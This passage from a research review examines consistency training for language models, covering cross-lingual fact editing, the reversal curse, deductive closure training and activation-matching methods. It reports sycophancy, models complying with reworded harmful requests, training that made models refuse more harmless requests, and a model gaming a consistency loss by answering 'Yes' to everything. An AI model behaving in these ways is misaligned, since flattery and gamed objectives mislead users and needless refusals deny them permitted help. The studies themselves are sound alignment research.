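The improvement extended to languages left out of training. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on Bengali and French, it gained 15.7 points on those languages and 18.2 on the others. When it trained on Bengali alone, it gained 23.8 points on Bengali and 15.6 on the others. The Bengali result is puzzling because, with one training language, the combined target is identical to the same-language target, which had raised the average by only 4.6 points when training covered every language. It is therefore hard to say how much of the transfer comes from agreement between languages.

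CALM provides weaker evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that adding French and Chinese to English-only training raised accuracy in three untrained languages by 0.5 to 1.5 points. But in two of them, German and Japanese, accuracy remained below the original model's reported accuracy.

Mathematics also suits voting, because wrong numerical answers are less likely to coincide than wrong choices among four options. It tests a skill that can carry over between languages, so the results are weaker evidence of whether a fact learned in Spanish has become available in Italian. A model can even reach high accuracy in many languages by relying on one. After fine-tuning on long English reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 75.6%, and Elhady and colleagues found that it reasoned in English before answering in the language of the question.

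### Testing for consistency beyond accuracy

Diskind and colleagues developed a test of whether consistency rises more than improved accuracy would explain. They applied it to prompting methods, but it would work equally well for comparing a model before and after consistency training.

The test sorts pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both right, one right, and both wrong. It takes the rate of agreement within each group under the old method and applies it to the sizes of the groups under the new one:

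expected consistency = Σ (old rate of agreement in the group) × (new share of pairs in the group)

Suppose the two answers in a pair always agree when both are right, never agree when only one is right, and agree 30% of the time when both are wrong. If, with the new method, both answers are right in 60% of pairs, one is right in 20%, and neither is right in 20%, the expected consistency is 60% + 0% + 6% = 66%. If the observed consistency is 70%, accuracy does not explain the remaining 4 percentage points.

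Diskind and colleagues compared direct answers with a method that works through each question in 13 languages and takes a majority vote. Consistency rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. The new mix of right and wrong answers was expected to raise it to 68.1%, which accounts for about three quarters of the rise and leaves 6.0 points unexplained. Letting the model choose one language to work in left 4.3 points unexplained. Both differences were statistically significant in tests that held the three groups constant.

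The rest of the increase in consistency is not necessarily an improvement. Two right answers almost always agree, and a right answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so the extra consistency must come mostly from pairs in which both answers are wrong and the model now makes the same mistake in both languages. In the example above, agreement among pairs with two wrong answers would have to rise from 30% to 50%.

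Voting is a simpler explanation for a mistake shared by two languages than the possibility that both now draw on the same information. The method collects votes from the same 13 languages whatever language the question is asked in, so it tends to produce the same answer, right or wrong. The model's weights never change, and its knowledge stays as divided as before. Consistency beyond what accuracy explains is therefore not enough to show integration.

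### Editing a fact in one language

A more direct test is to change a fact in one language and check whether the model's answers in other languages change too. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on models with 7 billion parameters, using facts in 13 languages and 7 scripts.

For each language, the researchers selected 500 facts that the model got right and edited the model to replace each one with a plausible falsehood, such as a different birthplace for a famous person. Their main editing method, MEMIT, adjusts weights in the middle layers, where models appear to retrieve facts. They then asked the model about each edited fact in the other languages and counted how often it gave the new false answer. Two other editing methods produced similar patterns.

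Agreement was much more common than sharing. BLOOM, a model designed to be multilingual, had the highest averages between languages with different scripts. When it got a fact right in one such language, it also got it right in the other 36% of the time, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Mistral, a model built mainly for English, averaged 54.7% for agreement and 37.6% for sharing between languages with the same script.

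Pairs of languages sometimes ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which use the Cyrillic script, agreed more with languages in the Latin script than with each other, but edits transferred more readily among the three than between the two scripts. Most models also showed considerable agreement among Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, but little sign of a shared representation.

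Answers in two languages can therefore agree without a common source, because a model can learn the same fact separately from texts in each language. None of these models had gone through consistency training, so the result does not show what that training does.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the knowledge is separate either. Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods target particular parts of the network and may miss connections elsewhere. An edit might change only the route from the English form of a name to a fact, leaving the route from the Russian form intact. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that a model's consistency across two languages correlates strongly with its ability to translate the names in a fact between them, which supports the idea that names matter. Names often look alike in languages that share a script, which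 could help explain why edits transfer more easily between those languages.

Later editing studies also find that the languages remain partly separate. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that Chinese and English edits can be added together without interfering with each other, although its analysis of the mechanism covers only one layer and one class of editing methods. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies two ways an edit can fail to transfer to another language. The edit may barely affect the model's internal representation in that language, or it may push the representation in a different direction than an edit made in that language would require.

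The same study comes closest to testing the effect of consistency training. Making representations more similar across languages helped edits spread, but it did not consistently make editing more successful and could affect performance on other tasks. No published experiment appears to have repeated the editing test on a model trained to give consistent answers. Researchers could do this by making the same English edits to a model before and after DCO and checking whether more of them reach Swahili in the trained model.

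## Tests of whether agreement reaches logical consequences

Agreement between paraphrases or translations concerns a single piece of information. Questions about logical consequences are a stricter test because they can require a model to combine several.

Suppose one training document states that Lena Voss won the 2019 Orrin Prize, and another, on a different subject, states that she teaches in Tartu. No document states which city the 2019 winner teaches in. Consistency training on paraphrases could make the model reliable on both facts, in any wording, and still leave it unable to answer where the 2019 winner teaches.

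Researchers need to ask the model for each fact separately, as well as check that it can draw the conclusion when the prompt states both. If the model recalls one fact 90% of the time and the other 80%, and its lapses are independent, it recalls both 72% of the time and cannot be expected to score much higher on the conclusion. If the training data also includes the sentence "The 2019 winner teaches in Tartu", a right answer may only mean that the model learned that sentence. Asking about a further consequence, such as the country where the winner works, would then be a better test.

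### Facts learned in one direction only

The simplest logical consequences follow from a single premise. Elga and Rayo's Jack could say that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H but not who lives in 23-H, and language models have the same difficulty. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They worded each fact in 30 ways, always keeping the name and description in the same order, then used new wordings to test the model. When the test question gave the description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first. If they had put the name first, the model was almost never right, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

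The model had therefore passed one test of integration by transferring the fact to untrained wordings, but it failed to reach the most basic logical consequence. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts stated in both orders did not help. Models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the obstacle was not their ability to reason. Written reasoning may not help either, since the model would first have to recall the fact from the description.

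The pattern is similar but weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities. When Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it answered correctly 33% of the time. They did not know what GPT-4's training data contained, and GPT-4's training to protect privacy may have made it reluctant to answer. But Meta's original Llama models, which had no such privacy training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

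The effect depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals, but because the models practiced the missing direction during training, it does not show that a model can derive one direction from the other.

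### Training on a model's own inferences

If a model can draw conclusions from premises in its prompt, developers can have it write those conclusions down and then train it on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They compared three ways of giving the model the same information: placing the documents in the prompt, fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning on them together with inferences a model had drawn from them.

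In the test using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model had to choose the right name from four. Its accuracy on reversed facts was close to 100% when the documents were in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training. Adding the inferences to the training data raised accuracy to nearly the level reached with the documents in the prompt.

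Another test used pairs of premises with nonsense words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance, but Lampinen and colleagues note that word associations could explain some of this result, since "troff" and "yomp" both appear near "glon". Putting the premises in the prompt worked much better, and fine-tuning with added inferences improved performance further.

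These gains are weak evidence that the model combines separate facts when it answers. One of the prompts used to generate inferences includes examples of reversed comparisons, so the extra training data probably contained many of the reversed facts in the test. In terms of Elga and Rayo's access table, the method adds entries for particular questions, while integration would also change entries that it did not add.

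A larger dataset came closer to testing this. Its 2,200 short documents described 110 categories of animals and objects, again with nonsense names. For some categories, the documents stated only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. For example, someone told only that a grud is a mammal could infer that it is warm-blooded. The task remained very difficult even with the added inferences. Putting the documents in the prompt helped little, so the inference itself may have been too hard, and the failure does not prove that the information was divided.

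Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals on this dataset, but had produced almost none for isolated facts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact makes it easier to connect eagles with birds. This could be a modest form of integration, or only a stronger association between words.

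### Deductive Closure Training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, add a check for contradictions before training on a model's inferences. The *deductive closure* of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Deductive Closure Training (DCT) approximates part of it:

1. Take a seed statement, either from a trusted source or written by the model.
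2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
3. Use the model to estimate the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.
4. Label every statement true or false. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. Among the labellings that satisfy this rule, choose the most probable.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact checking, also train it to answer "False" to the others.

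The probability of a labelling is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Suppose the seed is "Bulls are enraged by the colour red", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model gives 0.3 to an implication, that bulls charge red capes more readily than blue ones, and 0.8 to a contradiction, that bulls react in the same way to every colour. If the seed is labelled true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is labelled false, the other two can take their more probable labels, false for the implication and true for the contradiction, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. DCT therefore labels the seed false, and training teaches the model that the colour makes no difference.

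The result changes if the misconception extends to the related statements. With probabilities of 0.7 for the implication and 0.3 for the contradiction, labelling the seed true scores 0.294 and labelling it false scores 0.196, so DCT trains the model on the misconception and its consequence. If researchers trust the seed, they fix its label as true and discard any generated statement that conflicts with it. The quality of the training data then depends on the seed's source, and DCT would train the model on a false seed and its implications even if the model had rated the seed improbable.

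Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of DCT, using seeds the model generates itself, raises the probability of a correct answer if the seeds are correct often enough and seeing a correct seed helps the model answer the new question. If at least 80% of the seeds are correct and the model is right 40% of the time, seeing a correct seed has to raise its accuracy to at least 50% on average. These conditions are least likely to hold where a model has a widespread misconception. Pres and colleagues compare DCT to one round of a general procedure that finds the consistent distribution closest to the model's own and trains the model towards it.

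### What DCT changed

Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. The first test was CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. They also used 250 pairs of similar claims of which only one is true, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". With seeds written by the model, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy, main set | Accuracy, paired claims | Pairs with both claims judged true |
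|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt with examples | 71.7% | 63.2% | 34.4% |
| Seeds only | 80.0% | 72.2% | 20.4% |
| Seeds, implications and contradictions | 83.5% | 73.0% | 19.2% |

Training on the seeds alone produced most of the improvement, including nearly all of the fall in contradictory judgments. Adding implications and contradictions improved results on the main set further, but the gain was not statistically significant. Practice at judging claims may therefore explain much of the result. The check for contradictions did matter, since accuracy on the main set was only 77.5% when Akyürek and colleagues trained on the generated statements without it.

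Trusted seeds did not produce a better model than self-made seeds on this test. Starting from 20 labelled claims, DCT reached 80.6%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on those claims. But DCT generated only 40 statements with the trusted seeds and 586 with the self-made ones, so the comparison does not show which kind of seed is better. Combining the two sets gave 84.9%.

The second test comes closer to the example of the prize. MQuAKE gives a model new, counterfactual information and asks questions that combine it with something the model already knows. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, for instance, the model should also give a new answer when asked for the prime minister's wife. For this test, Akyürek and colleagues added a version of DCT that first has the model recall related facts and then combines them with the new one. They converted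 the results into questions and answers for training:

| Method | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT, which edits weights directly | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo, which looks facts up in an external memory | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| DCT with direct implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT with related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
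| DCT with both | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, the model almost never answered questions about its consequences correctly. It did so more often after DCT, especially when it had recalled the second premise before training. But the model also combined the premises before training, with both in its context. If the generated data included the prime minister's wife, the trained model could answer the test question without combining the premises. Accuracy on conclusions missing from the generated data would have been the best evidence of integration, but Akyürek and colleagues did not report it separately.

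Akyürek and colleagues also tested reversals. After training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model identified the child 48.3% of the time with DCT and 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. For names and descriptions, accuracy on reversals was only 10.7% in one direction and 15.7% in the other. They acknowledge that a version of DCT designed for this test could simply generate all the answers. They used a general prompt instead, which makes the result more informative about the method, but it still does not show whether the model inferred the answers at test time or recalled conclusions written earlier.

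### Turning a logical rule into a loss

Another approach is to train on rules directly. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) does this with a *semantic loss*, the negative logarithm of the total probability that a model gives to combinations of answers a rule allows. The facts and rules come from outside the model, so this is not consistency training in the strict sense.

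The rule "A implies B" forbids only one combination, in which A is true and B is false. If the two probabilities are independent, the loss is

−log [ 1 − *p*(A) (1 − *p*(B)) ].

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to A, "a daffodil is a flower", and 0.4 to B, "a daffodil is mortal". The loss is 0.78. Raising *p*(B) to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.09, but lowering *p*(A) to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.06. The model can therefore satisfy the rule by rejecting a true premise instead of accepting the conclusion.

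To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also use the known truth value of A. When A is true, the only allowed combination is that both statements are true, and the loss becomes

−log [ *p*(A) *p*(B) ] = −log *p*(A) − log *p*(B).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a model trained with the labels "A is true" and "B is true". The rule supplies the label for the conclusion for facts used in training, so the model does not have to infer it, and any evidence of integration must come from facts not used in training.

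Calanzone and colleagues trained models on facts about seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested them on 85 other animals and plants. Training Macaw-large, an older question-answering model, on premises and rules raised the share of applicable test rules that its answers satisfied from 83% to 99%. Fine-tuning it on the premises alone lowered the share from 83% to 72%, partly because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. When they supplied three quarters of all the facts, including conclusions, both methods reached 98%, so the rules helped most when labels were missing.

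They also trained Llama 2 7B. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and cover the new animals and plants. The last column is the share of cases in which the model gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation:

| Training | Accuracy (F1 score) | Implications respected | Negations respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
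| Implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implications alone, the model almost always gave the same verdict on "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". It had learned to satisfy implication rules without applying the information to the closely related question of negation, as expected from output smoothing. Training on both kinds of rule gave better results overall, but those results don't show whether consistency extends to a kind of rule left out of training.

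A test on EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments, shows how consistency scores can mislead. Every statement in it is true, so a model that always answers "yes" breaks no rule. When it had to answer "yes" or "no", the implication-trained model scored about 0.99, with 2,557 "yes" answers, 78 invalid answers and no "no" answers. The model trained on both kinds of rule scored lower, and when it had to answer "true" or "false", it rejected two thirds of the statements.

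In the most relevant experiment for integration, Calanzone and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B about six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 more specific members of those classes. A model that learns something new about dogs should apply it to poodles, because it already knows that poodles are dogs. Accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, compared with 0.47 for a model without this training that was given two examples. The model could have inferred the answers from two separately learned premises, or the new facts could have transferred because poodles and dogs have similar representations. Calanzone and colleagues attribute some of their other transfer results to similarity. The trained model still gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation in 58% of cases, so a general tendency to answer "yes" may also have raised accuracy. A better test would teach the model something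 about mammals and check whether its answers change for dolphins but not for sharks.

### Reconciling answers outside the model

A separate program can also resolve contradictions without changing the model. In *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), the program stores a model's yes-or-no answers and its confidence in each. A solver then looks for the set of answers that breaks the fewest important rules while overriding as little of the model's confidence as possible. For example, the model Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would also have conflicted with its answer that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

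The system also reminds the model of relevant earlier answers. Macaw said that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. With both mechanisms, consistency rose from 72.5% to 97.0%, and the F1 score for accuracy rose from 69.3 to 86.6. These gains relied on rules that people had selected and checked. The solver also made mistakes. It reversed the correct answer that a rat is not a cat, because rats have tails, catch mice and share other features with cats.

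A later system, REFLEX, gets the rules from a model as well. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) prompt the model to explain each possible answer, then to explain the statements in that explanation, and so on. This produces a network averaging more than 350 statements and rules per question. They check whether the model accepts each statement and each step, and a solver reconciles the results. In one example, the model's answer was that spiders give birth to live young, and its explanation included the claim that a spider is a rodent. REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy.

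In both systems, the solver draws conclusions by combining information that the model had not combined. The model's weights stay the same, so anyone who queries it directly will still get the old contradictions. In BeliefBank, when a person corrected an average of six wrong answers early in a run, final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 points beyond the direct effect of those corrections. The solver had carried the corrections to other answers in the memory without changing the model.

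## Measurements inside the model after consistency training

Matching answers often can't show whether a model draws on one shared source or on separate copies that happen to agree, so researchers also look at activations.

A model can also give contradictory answers when both draw on the same information. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Across five models, ratings and yes-or-no answers relied on many of the same components in the middle and later layers, while separate components near the end produced the requested format. Disabling the shared components made grading collapse, but in four of the models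 it harmed performance on knowledge tests no more than disabling random components did. In a case like this, training would only need to fix how the model converts a shared judgment into the requested format.

### Copying activations from the clean prompt

*Activation patching* copies activations recorded on one prompt into the model's run on another. If the answer changes, the copied activations affect it. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used patching to test whether removing a cue's effect on activations would also remove its effect on answers. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a plain question. They then gave it the same question with a cue, such as a remark that a maths expert usually answers B, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones. They stopped patching when the model began its response.

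When the user suggested a wrong answer, the unpatched model avoided it 49% of the time. Patching every layer and position raised this to 86%, which is unsurprising because replacing everything the model computed from the prompt nearly deletes the cue. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the cue's influence after patching stopped. Patching only layer 20 raised the rate to 65%. Earlier layers still carried traces of the cue, which could affect the model as it wrote its response.

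### Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce something like the patched state on its own. The loss is

loss = E [ ‖ *h*_new(wrapped) − *h*_old(clean) ‖² ]

Here *h*_new is the residual stream in the model being trained, *h*_old is the residual stream in a frozen copy of the original model, and E averages over layers and matching token positions. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. If the residual stream had only two numbers, (5, 1) on the wrapped prompt and (3, 4) on the clean one, this sum would be 2² + 3² = 13.

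The loss covers only the ending that the two prompts share. If the cue comes before the question, this ending includes the whole question but not the cue, whose tokens have no counterpart in the other prompt. When Irpan and colleagues trained on all positions, the model's behaviour became unstable. The shared ending is never empty, because every prompt finishes with the same marker, but it can be very short if the added text comes last. ACT was less effective in such cases, though it still had some effect.

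Unlike BCT, ACT trains on prompts and not on responses, so it gives the model no direct information about what to answer.

### How ACT and BCT compare

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with and without wrong suggestions:

| Model | Avoids the wrong suggestion: original | ACT | BCT | Accuracy without a suggestion: original | ACT | BCT |
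|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

ACT and BCT did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already avoided most wrong suggestions, ACT's gain was within the margin of error, while BCT's was about 3 points. ACT also lowered that model's accuracy on plain questions by 2.5 points. Because the suggestions were wrong in both training and testing, the results don't show whether the models would still follow a correct one.

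After ACT, Gemma 2 2B remained well below the 86% reached with full patching. The figure was even lower, at 60.0%, when Irpan and colleagues updated only the second half of the layers, which suggests that the earlier layers also matter.

Using each model's own responses also mattered in BCT. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 lowered its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

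Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests more consistently, using cases where a model refused a plain request but complied with an altered version. BCT was much more effective than ACT, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, average compliance with harmful requests on two tests fell from 57.5% to 38.1% with ACT and 5.7% with BCT. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 93.8% to 88.3% with ACT and 75.5% with BCT. Combining the two losses gave nearly the same result as BCT alone.

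### Activations moved apart while answers converged

Irpan and colleagues found that the distance between Gemma 3 4B's activations on the clean and wrapped prompts rose during BCT. It should have fallen if BCT worked by making the model process both prompts in the same way. ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. Yet both methods reduced sycophancy in this model by about the same amount, so they seem to work differently.

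The distance may have risen under BCT because BCT changed how the model processes both prompts, so the rise does not establish that BCT only smooths outputs while ACT changes the underlying process. The plotted distance appears to be ACT's own loss, which compares the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt with the *original* model's activations on the clean one. Suppose an activation was 10 on the clean prompt and 12 on the wrapped one before BCT, and 15 and 16 afterwards. The gap between the prompts has halved, from 2 to 1, but the distance from the original clean value has tripled, from 2 to 6.

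Raw distance also gives most weight to the largest activations, whether or not they affect the answer. Africa and Mani note that activations can reach 100 to 300 or more. A 5% change in an activation of 200 adds 100 to the squared distance, while a change from 2 to −2 adds only 16, even if the smaller change reverses the answer.

Some difference should remain in any case, because a model has to represent what the user said to respond to it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that this representation is partly separate from the choice of answer. They studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. Patching showed that the opinion began to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. The opinion was brought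 in by a small set of *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models they tested, the signal was spread over more heads.

Training could therefore stop the opinion from influencing the answer without removing the difference in activations.

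ACT's small effect on BCT's loss is also hard to interpret because that loss can stay high if the model gives the same answer in different words.

The model only has to cancel the effect of one added sentence to make the activations identical, so even identical activations would not show that separately stored facts had merged. The plot also covers only one 4-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

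### Matching feed-forward states and attention patterns

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods that match other parts of the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, whose heads collect information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately.

Each head divides its attention over the available tokens in proportions that add up to one. *Attention matching* makes these proportions similar on the clean and wrapped prompts. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and stays finite even if one of them gives a token no weight. *Feed-forward matching* compares the activations inside the feed-forward part by cosine distance, which ignores their size, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count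 as identical. The feed-forward weights stay fixed, so the model can match these activations only by changing what attention passes to the feed-forward part.

The table gives averages over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The middle columns show how much of the original biased reasoning rate remained on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how often the models agreed with users' views on topics such as politics and philosophy, where 50% would mean no sycophancy:

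| Training | Bias left, held-out set | Bias left, MMLU | Agreement with users' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| Feed-forward matching | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| Attention matching | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the cue's influence on multiple-choice questions, but the models still usually agreed with users' views. Matching activations therefore did little to reduce sycophancy in general. BCT's average in the last column is lower mostly because Gemma 3 27B's agreement fell from 92% to 46%.

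BCT did much worse in Gautam and colleagues' experiments than in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. On Gemma 3 4B, which both studies used, Gautam and colleagues measured a biased reasoning rate on MMLU of 52.0% before BCT and 52.4% after it. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and updated the model's attention weights directly, while Gautam and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. These differences may explain part of the gap.

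Attention matching was the only method that clearly reduced average compliance with harmful requests. But it made Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training, more compliant. On one test, that model's compliance rose from 6% to 27%.

Internal methods need a clean counterpart for every token they compare. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so if misleading text appears only after the prompt, the activations on the prompt are the same with and without it. The internal losses then have almost nothing to correct. BCT compares outputs after the misleading text, and it removed the text's effect completely in both models tested.

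Long conversations cause a similar problem. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns. On everyday prompts, another model rated 62% of Gemma's final responses as highly distressed in tone. BCT reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original question and nothing that corresponded to the rejected answers, so the internal methods had no clear target for how to respond to them.

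In another test, harmless biographical facts in the prompt led a Gemma model to answer as the person they described. Training on facts about one person, with either BCT or feed-forward matching, stopped this for all 44 people tested. But feed-forward matching also changed the model's answers to ethical questions when the facts were about people such as Darwin and Mandela. A judge model's average rating of those answers fell from 90 to 60 out of 100 after feed-forward matching, but rose to 100 after BCT.

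Training on users' suggestions did little damage to general knowledge. MMLU accuracy without a cue stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original for every model and method. Some of the other training lowered accuracy more. After training on the conversations with repeated rejections, Gemma 3 27B fell from 78.6% to 77.5% with BCT and to about 74.5% with the internal methods, although a control model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions also fell to 74.8%. Using ACT against misleading text placed after the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%.

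Gautam and colleagues also tested arithmetic, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions after training on users' suggestions or harmful requests. Average scores changed by at most 1.3 points, but each Gemma model's average was identical to three decimal places after every training method. This would be very unlikely if training had changed any answers, so the tests may not have used the trained weights.

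### Comparing the corrections the methods learned

Gautam and colleagues then compared the original Gemma 3 4B with its trained versions on 300 questions that each included a wrong suggestion. For each training method, they calculated the average change in activations. They compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

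At layer 13, the similarity among the three internal methods averaged about 0.75 for attention outputs and 0.79 for feed-forward outputs. Their similarity to BCT was near zero at that layer, and at layer 28 it was between −0.22 and −0.45 for feed-forward outputs. A control model fine-tuned without a consistency objective did not share the internal methods' direction. Training with any one internal method lowered the losses of the other two, while training with BCT mostly lowered its own loss.

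In a patching experiment on questions where only the ACT-trained model avoided the wrong suggestion and answered correctly, copying its residual stream at layer 26 into the original model corrected 78% of the answers. However, layer 26 is late in a 34-layer network. If the answer is already determined by then, the patch may mostly copy the answer rather than the process that produced it.

In a blog post about the work, Gautam and colleagues write that BCT "seems to find a different fix". But BCT hardly reduced sycophancy in this model, so its different direction may not be a fix. Comparing the methods in a model where both work would be more informative.

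### The few other studies of internal changes

Very few studies have compared a model's internals before and after consistency training. None appears to have tested whether facts that the model could previously recall only in separate contexts came to share a representation. Even for sycophancy, *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) states that the link between the internal changes made by later training and the resulting behaviour is insufficiently understood.

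*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) suggests why training on one cue can help with others, although its models were not consistency-trained. The researchers tested four kinds of cue from the BCT benchmark, including a user's suggestion and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. In three models, restoring eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to a wrong answer. Doing the same to random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

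If the model uses the same heads to follow different cues, BCT could reduce several biases by weakening that one mechanism, without combining any facts. This would also fit the finding that BCT did not make GPT-3.5 more consistent across paraphrases, which contain no cue. Shared heads are probably not the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the effect of asking "Are you sure?" relies on different heads from the effect of a stated opinion, yet BCT reduced the effect of that question on GPT-3.5 too.

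Gupta and colleagues also swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between versions of a model from before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning. When the prompt contained a user's suggestion, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's sensitivity to that suggestion. Researchers could do the same swap between a model and its BCT-trained version to measure how much of BCT's effect comes from changes in attention.

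*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) is the closest study of paraphrases. It examined MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For the same X-ray, the model leaned strongly towards "yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly towards "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" Before training, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature at layer 17 that was inactive for one wording and strongly active for the other. Removing its effect changed the "no" to "yes" and reduced the difference between the two answers by 28%, compared with an average of 8% for randomly chosen features.

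Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained the model on paraphrases. With a consistency loss alone, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything. When they added a loss based on correct answers, the share of questions with conflicting answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. They did not report measuring the feature again after training, so it is unclear whether the model stopped producing it or learned to rely on it less. Training layers 0 to 10 made the model's confidence more consistent across wordings than training the layers around the feature did, so the layers where an inconsistency is visible may not be the best ones to train.

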